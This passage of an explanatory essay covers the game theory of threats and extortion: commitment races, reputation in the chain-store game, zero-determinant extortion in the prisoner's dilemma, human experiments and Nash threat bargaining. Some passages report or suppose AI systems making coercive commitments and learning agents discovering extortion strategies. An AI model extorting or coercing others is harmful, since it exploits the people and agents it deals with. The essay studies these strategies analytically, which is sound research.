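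Conditional commitments also require some agreement about what is fair, which the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example lacked. If Alice sincerely believes that she deserves $55 of $100 and Bob that he deserves $60, their claims overlap by $15, and a rule that completely refuses every excessive demand destroys the whole $100. The revised version of the 2025 post makes the more modest claim that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, its method can keep the overlap from turning into a disaster. That would be useful, but it limits the damage from a race without removing the reason to join one.

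Kokotajlo also considered the reply that intelligent agents would see the danger and wait. He agreed that they would weigh the benefits of further thought, but argued that the advantage of moving early would still make them commit sooner than was good for the group. Intelligence alone doesn't remove a conflict between what is best for each agent and what is best for all of them. In the version of the game with unreliable commitments, both players understand the situation perfectly and still try to commit.

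It is harder to say how often these conditions would hold. Kokotajlo acknowledged that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human societies, but suggested that AI systems might be different because they could commit themselves by changing their code, others might find their commitments easier to believe, and some of them might be hard to retaliate against. He did not claim that disastrous commitments were the likely outcome, and said he was not certain that the problem was a big one. Much depends on whether such agents would care about their reputations, because he thought that in most ordinary circumstances reputation was enough to stop even a consequentialist from giving in to a bully.

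## Reputation and extortion in repeated games

Concern for reputation gives a target a reason to refuse threats and a threatener a reason to punish refusal. If Alice harms Bob after he refuses her demand, she gets nothing from him, but the next person she threatens may see the harm and give in. Whether this makes her threat to Bob credible depends on what later targets can learn about her from how she treated him.

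### The chain-store game

In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs both money. Every later competitor sees what happened. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

Backward induction gives the opposite answer, as it did when Alice could damage Bob's property only ten times. The chain won't fight in the last town, because no competitors are left to deter, so the last competitor opens a shop whatever has happened before. Fighting in the 19th town is therefore pointless too, and so on back to the first. If Alice makes her $40 demand to 20 targets in turn, they can all reason this way, so they all refuse.

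The argument holds even if the chain has fought every competitor so far. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that the next competitor would still expect the chain not to fight, because nothing it saw could make it less certain of what the chain would do. They attribute the paradox to this certainty.

### A small doubt about the threatener

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) assumed that competitors see a small chance that the chain is "strong" and prefers to fight. Otherwise, it is "weak" and would rather share a market than fight. Their model fits the running example with the same numbers. Suppose each of Alice's 20 targets initially believes there is a 10 percent chance that she is spiteful and will punish every refusal. Otherwise, she is ordinary and loses $10 each time she punishes someone.

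An ordinary Alice won't punish the last target, so he pays only if he thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that she is spiteful. This threshold is his critical risk.

The 19th target is harder to analyse. If an ordinary Alice always punished him for refusing, the punishment would tell the last target nothing. He would still put the chance of spite at 10 percent and refuse, so she would have wasted $10. If she never punished the 19th target, a punishment would prove that she was spiteful and the last target would certainly pay, so she would gain $30 by punishing after all. In equilibrium, an ordinary Alice punishes one refusal in six. A punishment then raises the last target's suspicion to

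0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6) = 0.4,

which makes him indifferent between paying and refusing. He pays a quarter of the time, which is just enough to cover her $10. The 19th target therefore faces a 25 percent risk of punishment and refuses.

If the 18th target refused, an ordinary Alice would punish him with a probability of 7/12. Including the 10 percent chance that she is spiteful, his risk of punishment is 62.5 percent, so he pays. She would certainly punish any earlier target who refused, so they all pay too. An ordinary Alice collects $720 from the first 18 targets and on average breaks even on the last two. If the targets had been sure she was ordinary, she would have collected nothing.

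In general, a target pays if his suspicion is above 0.4ⁿ, where *n* is the number of targets left, including him.

| Targets left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicion above which he pays** | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 0.07% |

Even a suspicion of one in a thousand would make everyone except the last seven pay. In an example from Kreps and Wilson where the critical risk is 50 percent, the same suspicion is enough when more than ten competitors remain.

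Alice must also care enough about the future. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, an ordinary Alice gives up at the first refusal if she values each payment at less than a fifth of the one before it. At exactly a fifth, the later payments together are worth $10 to her, which is what punishing costs her.

Milgrom and Roberts modelled the doubt differently, with competitors who think that the chain may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As this doubt shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that a fight takes place, but the chance that fighting would deter competitors does not. A market may therefore have no price wars because competitors are deterred by the fear of them. Milgrom and Roberts cite government studies that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals in the early twentieth century, though they concede that it is hard to tell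 whether the lines meant to deter others.

The doubt can also be about what other targets know. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that every target might know Alice is ordinary, yet be unsure whether the others know it. She would then have a reason to punish one target to impress the others, and each target would have a reason to pay.

Such small doubts have such large effects in this theory that Kreps and Wilson suspected an analyst could get almost any result by choosing the right doubt, and they saw nothing in game theory to guide that choice. Their model explains how a reputation for punishing could work, but its predictions about a particular threatener depend on what people already suspect about her.

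### A target with a reputation for refusing

Paying can invite further demands from the same person and threats from others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this may explain why many people feel strongly that they should not give in. The chain store argument shows how valuable a reputation for refusing could be.

Suppose Bob faces a long series of threateners. Each meets him once, knows how he answered earlier threateners, and can visibly commit to the same threat Alice made. If he considered each threat separately, he would pay. But the threateners think there is a 10 percent chance that he is stubborn and never pays.

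A threatener loses on average if the chance of a refusal is above 80 percent, so anyone who threatens Bob must think the chance is no higher than that. Each refusal therefore raises threateners' estimate of the chance that he is stubborn by a factor of at least 1/0.8, or 1.25. After ten refusals the estimate has risen from 10 percent to at least 93 percent, and nobody threatens him again. Building this reputation costs him at most $1,000. Paying would cost him $40 each time, so if he expects more than 25 threateners, he does better to refuse them all, even though he isn't stubborn.

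The threateners in this example have no reputations to protect, but if the same Alice and Bob meet repeatedly, both have one. Kreps and Wilson found that this leads to a war of attrition, in which an ordinary Alice pretends to be spiteful, an ordinary Bob pretends to be stubborn, and each waits for the other to give up. Each round of waiting costs Alice $10 and costs Bob $60 more than paying would. Whoever wins is $40 better off in each remaining round.

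The costs put Bob at a great disadvantage. In the version of the model where play is continuous, the contest is evenly balanced when

chance that Alice is spiteful = (chance that Bob is stubborn)⁶.

The exponent is 6, which is Alice's ratio of gain to loss (4) divided by Bob's (2/3). If people think there is a 10 percent chance that Bob is stubborn, the two are evenly matched only if the chance that Alice is spiteful is one in a million. If that chance is also 10 percent, an ordinary Bob gives in at once about 95 percent of the time.

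### The most that punishment can extract

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. If the game has no known end, threats can be credible even when the players know each other's preferences, as they were when Alice and Bob were neighbours indefinitely. Milgrom and Roberts note that an equilibrium with credible threats is easy to find for a chain store facing an endless series of competitors, but that the game has many other equilibria.

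The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, describes which average payoffs are possible in equilibrium when a game is repeated. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. Under mild conditions, if the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its minmax payoff.

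This sets a limit on extortion. In the example of the neighbours, the worst Alice can do to Bob is damage his property every week whatever he does, which costs him $10 a week if he pays nothing. The worst he can do to her is never pay, and she can then get $0 by doing nothing. Any regular payment between $0 and $10 a week is therefore possible in equilibrium. The strategies that supported a payment of $4 would also support $9, because missing a payment would save Bob $9 and cost him $10. At $11 he would rather put up with the damage. If he insured half of the damage, the limit would fall to $5.

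The folk theorem doesn't predict which of the possible payments the two players will settle on. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) gives this as one reason to study how players learn.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets *R*, and if both defect, each gets *P*. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The usual values are *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. In a single round, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

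If Alice always defects, Bob can do no better than defect too, so *P* is his minmax payoff. Call anything he gets above *P* his surplus. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player acting alone can fix the ratio between the two surpluses in a long game:

(own score − *P*) = χ × (opponent's score − *P*).

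The scores are averages per round, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, Alice's surplus is three times Bob's, however he plays.

Alice needs to remember only the last round to enforce this. Her strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Press and Dyson called such strategies "zero-determinant" because they derived them from a determinant that equals zero.

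Over a long game, Alice switches from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, give or take one switch. Her average change in cooperation from one round to the next is therefore zero, whatever Bob does. She can choose how her probability of cooperating changes after each outcome. If she makes that change proportional to her surplus minus three times Bob's, that difference must also average zero, so her average surplus is three times Bob's.

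The table applies this with a change of 1/26 per point, the middle of the range that keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

| Last round | Alice's surplus | Bob's surplus | Alice's − 3 × Bob's | Chance that Alice cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only Alice cooperated** | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only Bob cooperated** | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
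| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the four probabilities that Press and Dyson give for an extortion factor of 3.

Suppose Bob always cooperates. Alice switches to defecting after 4/26 of the rounds in which she cooperated, and back after 7/26 of those in which she defected. These switches balance when she cooperates in 7/11 of all rounds. Her average score is then (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Bob's is (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Both figures match the paper's. Alice's surplus of 30/11 is three times Bob's 10/11, and she scores more than the 3 each would get if both always cooperated.

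If Bob instead tosses a coin each round, Alice averages about 2.56 and he averages 1.52. If he always defects, both soon defect permanently and get 1 each.

### Why the opponent's best reply is to cooperate

Since Bob's surplus is always a third of Alice's, he can raise his own score only by raising hers by three times as much. Both scores are highest when he always cooperates. Defecting can win him 5 points in one round, but it makes Alice less likely to cooperate later, and on average he loses more than he gained.

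Alice can't raise the extortion factor without limit. As it grows, her best possible score approaches 13/3, but Bob's falls towards 1, which leaves him nothing to gain by cooperating. With a factor of 1, their surpluses are equal. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is one strategy that enforces this.

Bob can't escape Alice's extortion by remembering more of the game than she does. Press and Dyson proved that any strategy he bases on a longer history gives her the same score as some strategy with a memory as short as hers. They also simulated opponents that improved their own scores in small steps against an extortioner using a factor of 5. All ended at the extortioner's best outcome, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

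An extortionate strategy can work even if Bob doesn't know that Alice is demanding anything, whereas a spoken threat works only if the target understands it. Bob only has to learn by trial and error which choices give him higher payoffs. Alice also harms him in small amounts, by being less likely to cooperate after he defects, instead of through a single punishment that she might hesitate to carry out.

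Commitment matters again once Bob works out Alice's strategy. Press and Dyson distinguish opponents who merely adapt from those with a "theory of mind", who realise that Alice could change her strategy. Bob can then defect in the hope that she will settle for less. If he defects for good, his score falls from 1.91 to 1, but hers falls from 3.73 to 1, so she has more to lose. His resistance is pointless only if she has fixed her strategy. Alice also has to resist the temptation to defect every time, which would earn her 5 a round if Bob cooperated unconditionally.

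### Extortioners in evolving populations

Extortion need not spread through a population, even though an extortioner never scores less than its opponent over a long game. Suppose everyone uses the strategy in the table. In any pair, each player's surplus would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero, so each player gets 1. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) makes this point about extortioners in general. A newcomer who always cooperates gets 1.91 against the strategy in the table. The newcomer scores less than its opponent in every match but has a higher average score than the extortioners, so its strategy spreads.

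Extortion does better if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it, because extortioners then never play each other. Extortioners also do better if they can recognise one another. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones, but can be stable if their users have enough information to identify each other and still exploit everyone else.

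Other zero-determinant strategies are generous. Their baseline is the payoff for mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection, and the player who uses one bears the larger share of any shortfall. With the same factor of 3, if Bob's average is 0.2 below *R*, Alice's is 0.6 below it. She never outscores him, but two generous players who meet each get the full *R* of 3. According to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), by Stewart and Plotkin, generous strategies can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy in all but the smallest populations, and are hard to displace.

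### People against extortioners

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond to extortion. Sixty students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds for money against one of four computer strategies, two extortionate and two generous. The experimenters did not tell them how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. The stronger extortionate strategy had a factor of 3, like Alice's. Against all four strategies, a participant could earn the most by always cooperating.

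The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. Participants cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7 percent against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program.

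Refusing to cooperate was a costly punishment. A participant who cooperated 10 percent less often against the stronger extortioner lost about 1.1 cents a round and made the program lose 2.9 cents. The ratio of about 2.6 is close to the extortion factor of 3 that the strategy enforces, so the factor also determined how much the program lost for each cent the participant gave up. Hilbe and colleagues thought that too little time to learn what paid couldn't fully explain the refusals, because the generous strategies were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their choices.

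Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found conditions in which people did give in to extortion. They tested the same two strong strategies on 256 students, and varied whether the students knew they were playing a computer and whether they played 60 rounds or 500. Among those who knew and played 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous program 2.263. Participants cooperated about equally often with both, and in the last 60 rounds the extortioner's average rose to 3.127, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

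Neither change was enough by itself. When participants didn't know they were facing a computer, the generous program earned more even over 500 rounds, and when they knew but played only 60, the two programs earned about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to learn how a randomizing strategy responds. The result also fits Press and Dyson's remark about going to lunch, since refusing to cooperate is a way to bargain with a person but can't change a fixed program's strategy.

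In both experiments, the extortioner was a computer, which never abandoned its strategy. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, had people play each other and found that they do try to extort. The players succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

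Unequal power can make extortion profitable. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players in the stronger position behaved like extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 cents for the other 16, and the extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents. Outside rewards can have a similar effect. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

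People may also delegate extortion. In the experiment reported in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, several groups had to reach a shared target, and each group elected a representative to decide how much it would contribute. Members tended to vote for representatives who contributed less and left the other groups to make up the difference.

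### Learning agents that discover extortion

An agent trained by reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward, so it resembles the opponent that Press and Dyson had in mind. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) infers from their result that a learner that maximises its own reward will move to the point the extortioner has chosen, even though the extortioner's strategy consists of only four numbers.

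Learning agents can also discover such strategies without being programmed to use them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, recounts an earlier experiment with a training method called model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS). Most methods train an agent to do well against its opponents as they currently are. M-FOS rewards an agent for how it does over the whole period in which its opponent is learning, so the agent can profit from teaching the opponent to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned zero-determinant extortion.

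In several studies cited in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, ordinary learners trained together often failed to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both agents end up defecting, each gets a payoff of 1, the same as two extortioners playing each other.

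## Bargaining when each side can choose its threat

The models so far don't determine how much Bob pays, and the $40 demand was an assumption. Nash's theory of bargaining predicts a particular price. In this theory, Alice and Bob negotiate the price instead of Alice making a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and both know what will happen if they fail to agree.

### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining problem consists of the payoff pairs that two parties could reach by agreement, together with the disagreement point, the pair they receive if bargaining fails. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one agreement for each problem.

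*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) idealizes the parties as highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and assumes that each fully knows the other's preferences. Nash required a rule for such parties to meet four conditions:

- It never selects an agreement if another one would make both parties better off.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Measuring one party's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the agreement.
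- Ruling out agreements that the rule would not have selected anyway doesn't change the selection.

Only one rule, the Nash bargaining solution, meets all four conditions. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

If the parties care only about money and can pay each other, the rule splits the gains equally, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Suppose Alice and Bob can share $100 if they agree, and otherwise Alice gets $20 and Bob gets nothing. Agreement gains them $80 in total, so each gets $40 more than at the disagreement point. Alice ends up with $60 and Bob with $40.

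If Alice would get $50 without an agreement instead of $20, her share would rise to $75. It would also rise to $75 if her disagreement payoff stayed at $20 but Bob's fell from $0 to -$30. She gains 50 cents for each dollar she adds to her own disagreement payoff or subtracts from Bob's.

### Nash's model with threats

In the example above, the disagreement point comes from outside the negotiation. Harsanyi and Selten called this a situation with fixed threats. In a situation with variable threats, each party can choose how it would retaliate if they don't agree, and commit itself to doing so.

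Nash modelled variable threats in 1953. The model has three steps:

1. Each party commits itself to a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree.
2. The two threats together fix the disagreement point.
3. The parties divide the gains from avoiding that point according to the Nash bargaining solution.

Both parties foresee the third step when they choose their threats. If they can pay each other, a little algebra shows what they will choose. Let *M* be the largest total the parties can reach together, and let *a* and *b* be Alice's and Bob's payoffs if they carry out their threats. Agreement gains them *M* − *a* − *b*, and each gets half of that on top of the disagreement payoff:

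Alice gets *a* + (*M* − *a* − *b*)/2 = *M*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

Bob gets *b* + (*M* − *a* − *b*)/2 = *M*/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2

The threats don't affect *M*, so they matter only through the difference *a* − *b*, which Alice wants to maximize and Bob wants to minimize. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can prevent the first from exceeding. If the value is *v*, Alice gets (*M* + *v*)/2 and Bob gets (*M* − *v*)/2.

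In the running example, Alice and Bob's best total is $0, which they reach whenever neither does damage. If Alice commits to harming Bob, the disagreement point is (-10, -100) and the difference is 90. If she commits to doing nothing, the difference is 0. Bob cannot hurt her, so *v* is 90 and he pays (100 − 10)/2, or $45.

The price of $45 is halfway between the two parties' limits, $100 and -$10. Bob would pay up to $100 to avoid the damage. Alice has bound herself to cause the damage if they don't agree, so she would pay him up to $10 for an agreement that spared her the expense.

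*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Once the disagreement point is (-10, -100), Alice and Bob have $110 to gain by agreeing, and the calculation doesn't account for the fact that Alice created this gain by making the threat.

### Relative harm sets the price

The payment depends on how much more the threat would hurt Bob than Alice.

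| Damage to Bob | Cost to Alice | Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $45 |
| $100 | $40 | $30 |
| $100 | $100 | $0 |
| $200 | $20 | $90 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $495 |

If the damage cost Alice $500, she would do best not to commit to any threat, because under the formula she would otherwise pay Bob $200. Schelling was right to reject Luce and Raiffa's comparison of harms for take-it-or-leave-it demands, but the comparison matters when the target can bargain. A threat that would badly hurt its maker if carried out gives the maker a strong reason to settle, and a skilled opponent will exploit that.

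The second row of the table could represent a court that would fine Alice $30 for doing the damage. The fine saves Bob $15, even though Alice never pays it.

The parties always agree in this model, so nobody carries out a threat, and Alice has no reason to use the smallest threat that will work. A machine that did the damage with only 41 percent probability would bring her $18.45 instead of $45. Brinkmanship made sense when Bob might refuse or an accident might happen, but Nash's model excludes both.

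Bob can improve his terms with a threat of his own. Suppose he can do $60 of damage to Alice at a cost of $20 to himself. The table shows the disagreement point for each pair of threats, followed by the difference between Alice's payoff and Bob's.

| | Bob would do nothing | Bob would harm Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice would do nothing** | (0, 0), difference 0 | (-60, -20), difference -40 |
| **Alice would harm Bob** | (-10, -100), difference 90 | (-70, -120), difference 50 |

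Whatever the other threatens, Alice makes the difference larger by threatening harm, and Bob makes it smaller by doing the same. Both therefore threaten harm, so the value of the game is 50 and Bob pays $25.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* treats a counterthreat that Bob is certain to carry out as a change to Alice's threat. In its example, Alice can destroy $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500, and he can respond by destroying $2,000 of hers at a cost of $1,000. This is equivalent to a threat that would cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. The essay describes the counterthreat as a strong defence because Alice now has five times as much to lose. By Nash's formula, however, it lowers Bob's payment only from $4,750 to $4,250. The results differ because the essay's measure reflects the risk that Alice will have to carry out her threat, a risk she doesn't face in Nash's model.

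### Trade coercion between states

The economist Sebastian Kranz reached the same half-difference formula in a model of one country threatening another with a trade crisis. The model shows how much supply security a country would need. His main proposal, in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz 2026), is a system of certificates that would let countries secure supplies of important goods while keeping most of the gains from trade.

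Each country would come under political pressure in a crisis, from shortages at home and from firms and workers who had lost their export markets. Let *L* be this pressure on the defending country and *K* the pressure on the coercing one, measured in the same units as a concession. The disagreement point is (-*L*, -*K*), with the defender's payoff first. A concession of *x* moves the payoffs to (-*x*, *x*), so the Nash bargaining solution maximizes (*L* − *x*)(*K* + *x*), which gives

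*x* = (*L* − *K*)/2.

If Bob would lose 100 and Alice 10, the concession is again 45. The coercer starts a dispute only if it expects a positive concession, so the defender is safe if a crisis would hurt it no more than it would hurt the coercer. Kranz therefore finds that imports from a rival can add to a country's security if losing the sales would hurt the rival politically.

Kranz adds a social norm against giving in to coercion. Under this norm, domestic supply can fall by a certain share before the government comes under pressure. Suppose a country normally uses 200 units of a good and would have only 100 in a crisis, and its government comes under one unit of pressure for each missing unit. Without the norm, *L* is 100. If the public tolerates a 10 percent shortfall, *L* is 80 and the concession falls from 45 to 35. If it tolerates 45 percent, *L* is 10, the same as the coercer's loss,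 and the coercer gains nothing by starting a dispute. A country with a stronger norm therefore needs less of its supply to be secure.

This norm makes the crisis easier for the government to bear, but the government still bargains in the usual way over whatever pressure remains. The norm is therefore weaker than a refusal to yield, and the formula would not fit a country that refused all concessions on principle.

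The model also treats the losses in a crisis as given, whereas Nash let the parties choose their threats. Kranz does suggest that a coercer choosing among possible disruptions might stop buying a product if the lost sales would put more pressure on the defender than the shortage would put on the coercer. Alice makes the same comparison when she chooses a threat by the difference in harm. Kranz describes the crisis quantities as parts of a country's own assessment of its security and doesn't test the formula against actual disputes.

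### What the result assumes

The first assumption is that the parties can bind themselves to their threats. If Alice can't, she will do nothing when the talks fail, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and Bob pays nothing. The more likely her commitment is to hold, the more Bob pays. If both believe it has a 30 percent chance of holding, he pays 30 percent of $45, or $13.50. With the same belief, he would refuse a take-it-or-leave-it demand for $40, because 30 percent is below his critical risk of 40 percent.

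In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) doubts that Nash's threat model suits bargaining between people, to the extent that they can't credibly commit themselves. The model may suit long relationships better. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend the reasoning to repeated games in which the players can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less problematic there than in Nash's one-off game. The neighbours example suggests why, since Alice was willing to punish a missed payment to protect later ones.

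Nash also assumed that each side knows the other's payoffs. As an earlier section showed, bargaining can break down if only Bob knows how much the damage would hurt him. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) partly solves this problem by extending the threat-based solution to parties with private information, provided that both can verify that information afterwards. Forecasts of the weather or of market conditions qualify, but a person's private enjoyment of owning a work of art does not. An agreement could therefore take into account the market value of Bob's property but not its sentimental value to him. Kalai and Kalai concede that this condition severely restricts the use of their result.

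The parties must also agree on how to divide the gains. Any payment from Bob below $100 leaves both better off than if Alice carries out the threat. If Alice insists on $60 and Bob won't go above $30, they lose $110 between them, although both would have been better off with either amount. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* calls this a bargaining failure and warns that early artificial general intelligences might be prone to it in high-stakes negotiations.

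According to Kalai and Kalai, games in which players can sign contracts and make commitments have large sets of Nash equilibria. They therefore recommend a single solution as a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to choose because it stands out. Choosing a solution is easier when the parties can pay each other, because the rules proposed by Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten and others then give the same half-difference formula as Nash's rule, though they differ from it in general.

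All these solutions let Alice's threat determine the disagreement point, so theorists' agreement on the formula doesn't give Bob a reason to accept it. He may be willing to split gains equally and still object to counting it as a gain that Alice doesn't carry out her threat.

### Doing worse than without an agreement

In the running example, Bob ends up $45 worse off than in the equilibrium of the game without commitment, where he refuses and Alice does nothing. The same can happen when the parties could both gain from cooperating. In the following game, adapted from an example by Treutlein, Alice and Bob can each cooperate or defect as in the prisoner's dilemma, but Alice can also punish Bob.

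| | Alice cooperates | Alice defects | Alice punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob cooperates** | (4, 4) | (5, 2) | (2, -4) |
| **Bob defects** | (2, 5) | (3, 3) | (2, -3) |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each of them 3. If this were the disagreement point, they would agree to cooperate and each would get 4.

If they can commit to threats, Alice threatens to punish, and the best Bob can do is threaten to defect. The disagreement point becomes (2, -3). Carrying out these threats would leave Alice 1 worse off than in the equilibrium and Bob 6 worse off. If they can't pay each other but can agree on a lottery, the Nash bargaining solution gives a three-quarters chance that Alice defects while Bob cooperates, and a one-quarter chance that both cooperate. Alice gets 4.75 on average and Bob gets 2.5, which is less than he would have got if they had never negotiated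 and had both defected.

Bob does even worse if payments are allowed. The largest total is 8 and the value of the difference game is 5, so Alice gets 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and Bob gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. They both cooperate, and then he pays her 2.5.

Treutlein suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion. If so, they shouldn't measure their gains from a disagreement point that the other side chose in order to coerce them. They then need another disagreement point or another way of dividing the gains.

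### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai named the threat-based solution with side payments the cooperative-competitive, or "coco", value and gave it a simpler interpretation. Any two-player game with money payoffs is the sum of two games. In the first, both players receive the average of their original payoffs, so they have the same interests. In the second, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so their interests are completely opposed. Each player's coco value is the highest payoff in the first game plus that player's value in the second.

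In one example, the first player can do nothing, which gives both players $0, or make a sacrifice, which loses the first player $1 and gives the second $3. The sacrifice gives the higher average payoff, $1 per player. In the game of differences, the first player does best by doing nothing, which gives a difference of $0. Each player should therefore end up with $1, so the first makes the sacrifice and the second pays $2 for it.

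This seems fair, and the same method gives Alice $45 for not damaging Bob's property. The best average payoff is 0, and half the difference between their payoffs is 45 if she does the damage. Kalai and Kalai justify the value by principles of efficiency, fairness and stability, mainly as guidance for an arbitrator, and don't claim it describes how people actually bargain.

An arbitrator who followed the coco value would reward people for finding ways to hurt each other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor gives the example of a player who acquires an option that doesn't affect their own payoff but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value entitles the first player to $500. Players therefore have a reason to keep inventing worse options, even if they don't intend to use them.

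Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, traced the problem to the axiom that gaining an option never lowers a player's payoff, which is one of those that single out the coco value. Treutlein lists a similar axiom among those Nash used in 1953. Such an axiom can lead to paying threateners. If Alice can't help doing the damage, and Bob has a button that would stop it and give her $45, he would sensibly press it. If she then gains the option of doing nothing, the axiom implies that her payoff can't fall, so Bob must still give her at least $45.

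Diffractor rejects that last step. Bob might be willing to pay somebody who was unavoidably going to harm him, but it doesn't follow that he should pay somebody who could leave him alone. The game of Chicken is a counterexample to the axiom. A sensible opponent swerves if your car has no steering wheel through no fault of your own, but can demand that you do some of the swerving if you have one. The original game between Alice and Bob is another counterexample, because Alice gained $40 by giving up her option to do nothing. Nash's axiom is easier to accept if players can already commit to anything, since someone who can ignore an option at will can't be harmed by having it.

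### Using an equilibrium as the disagreement point

Diffractor's first proposal was to require the disagreement point to be an equilibrium of the underlying game, so that the parties could fall back only on something they would want to do if the talks failed. They would then split the gains equally, as before. In the running example, Alice would do nothing, so Bob would pay nothing. In the game with punishment, both would fall back on defecting and end up with 4 each.

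Diffractor preferred correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria for this purpose. In a correlated equilibrium, the players base their choices on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and none of them gains by deviating from the action it assigns them. These equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

However, a game can have many equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose between them. Ellsberg's table for Alice and Bob has two. In one of them, Bob pays because of an empty threat, so requiring an equilibrium doesn't rule out empty threats.

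A reader of the proposal objected that it would give parties an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining. If Alice spends $1 to become spiteful, so that she gains $5 by harming Bob, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (5, -100) and Bob's payment to her rises from nothing to $52.50. The reader also thought the disagreement point should reflect what would really happen if bargaining broke down, but pointed out that this is hard to observe if the parties reach an agreement.

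### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which changes what each side can claim as its bargaining strength. In a two-player game with side payments, it averages the results of two imaginary negotiations.

In the first, Alice commits herself to an action, and Bob would respond by doing whatever is best for himself. She can pay him to do what is best for the two of them together, but she has to leave him as well off as his own best response would. The most she can secure in this way is

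*A* = the best total after her action − Bob's best payoff after her action,

where she chooses the action that makes *A* as large as possible. Bob gets the rest of *M*. In the second negotiation they change places, and Bob secures a corresponding amount, *B*. Alice's average over the two is *M*/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2. The formula resembles the coco value, but it replaces the damage each side could do with the surplus each could extract.

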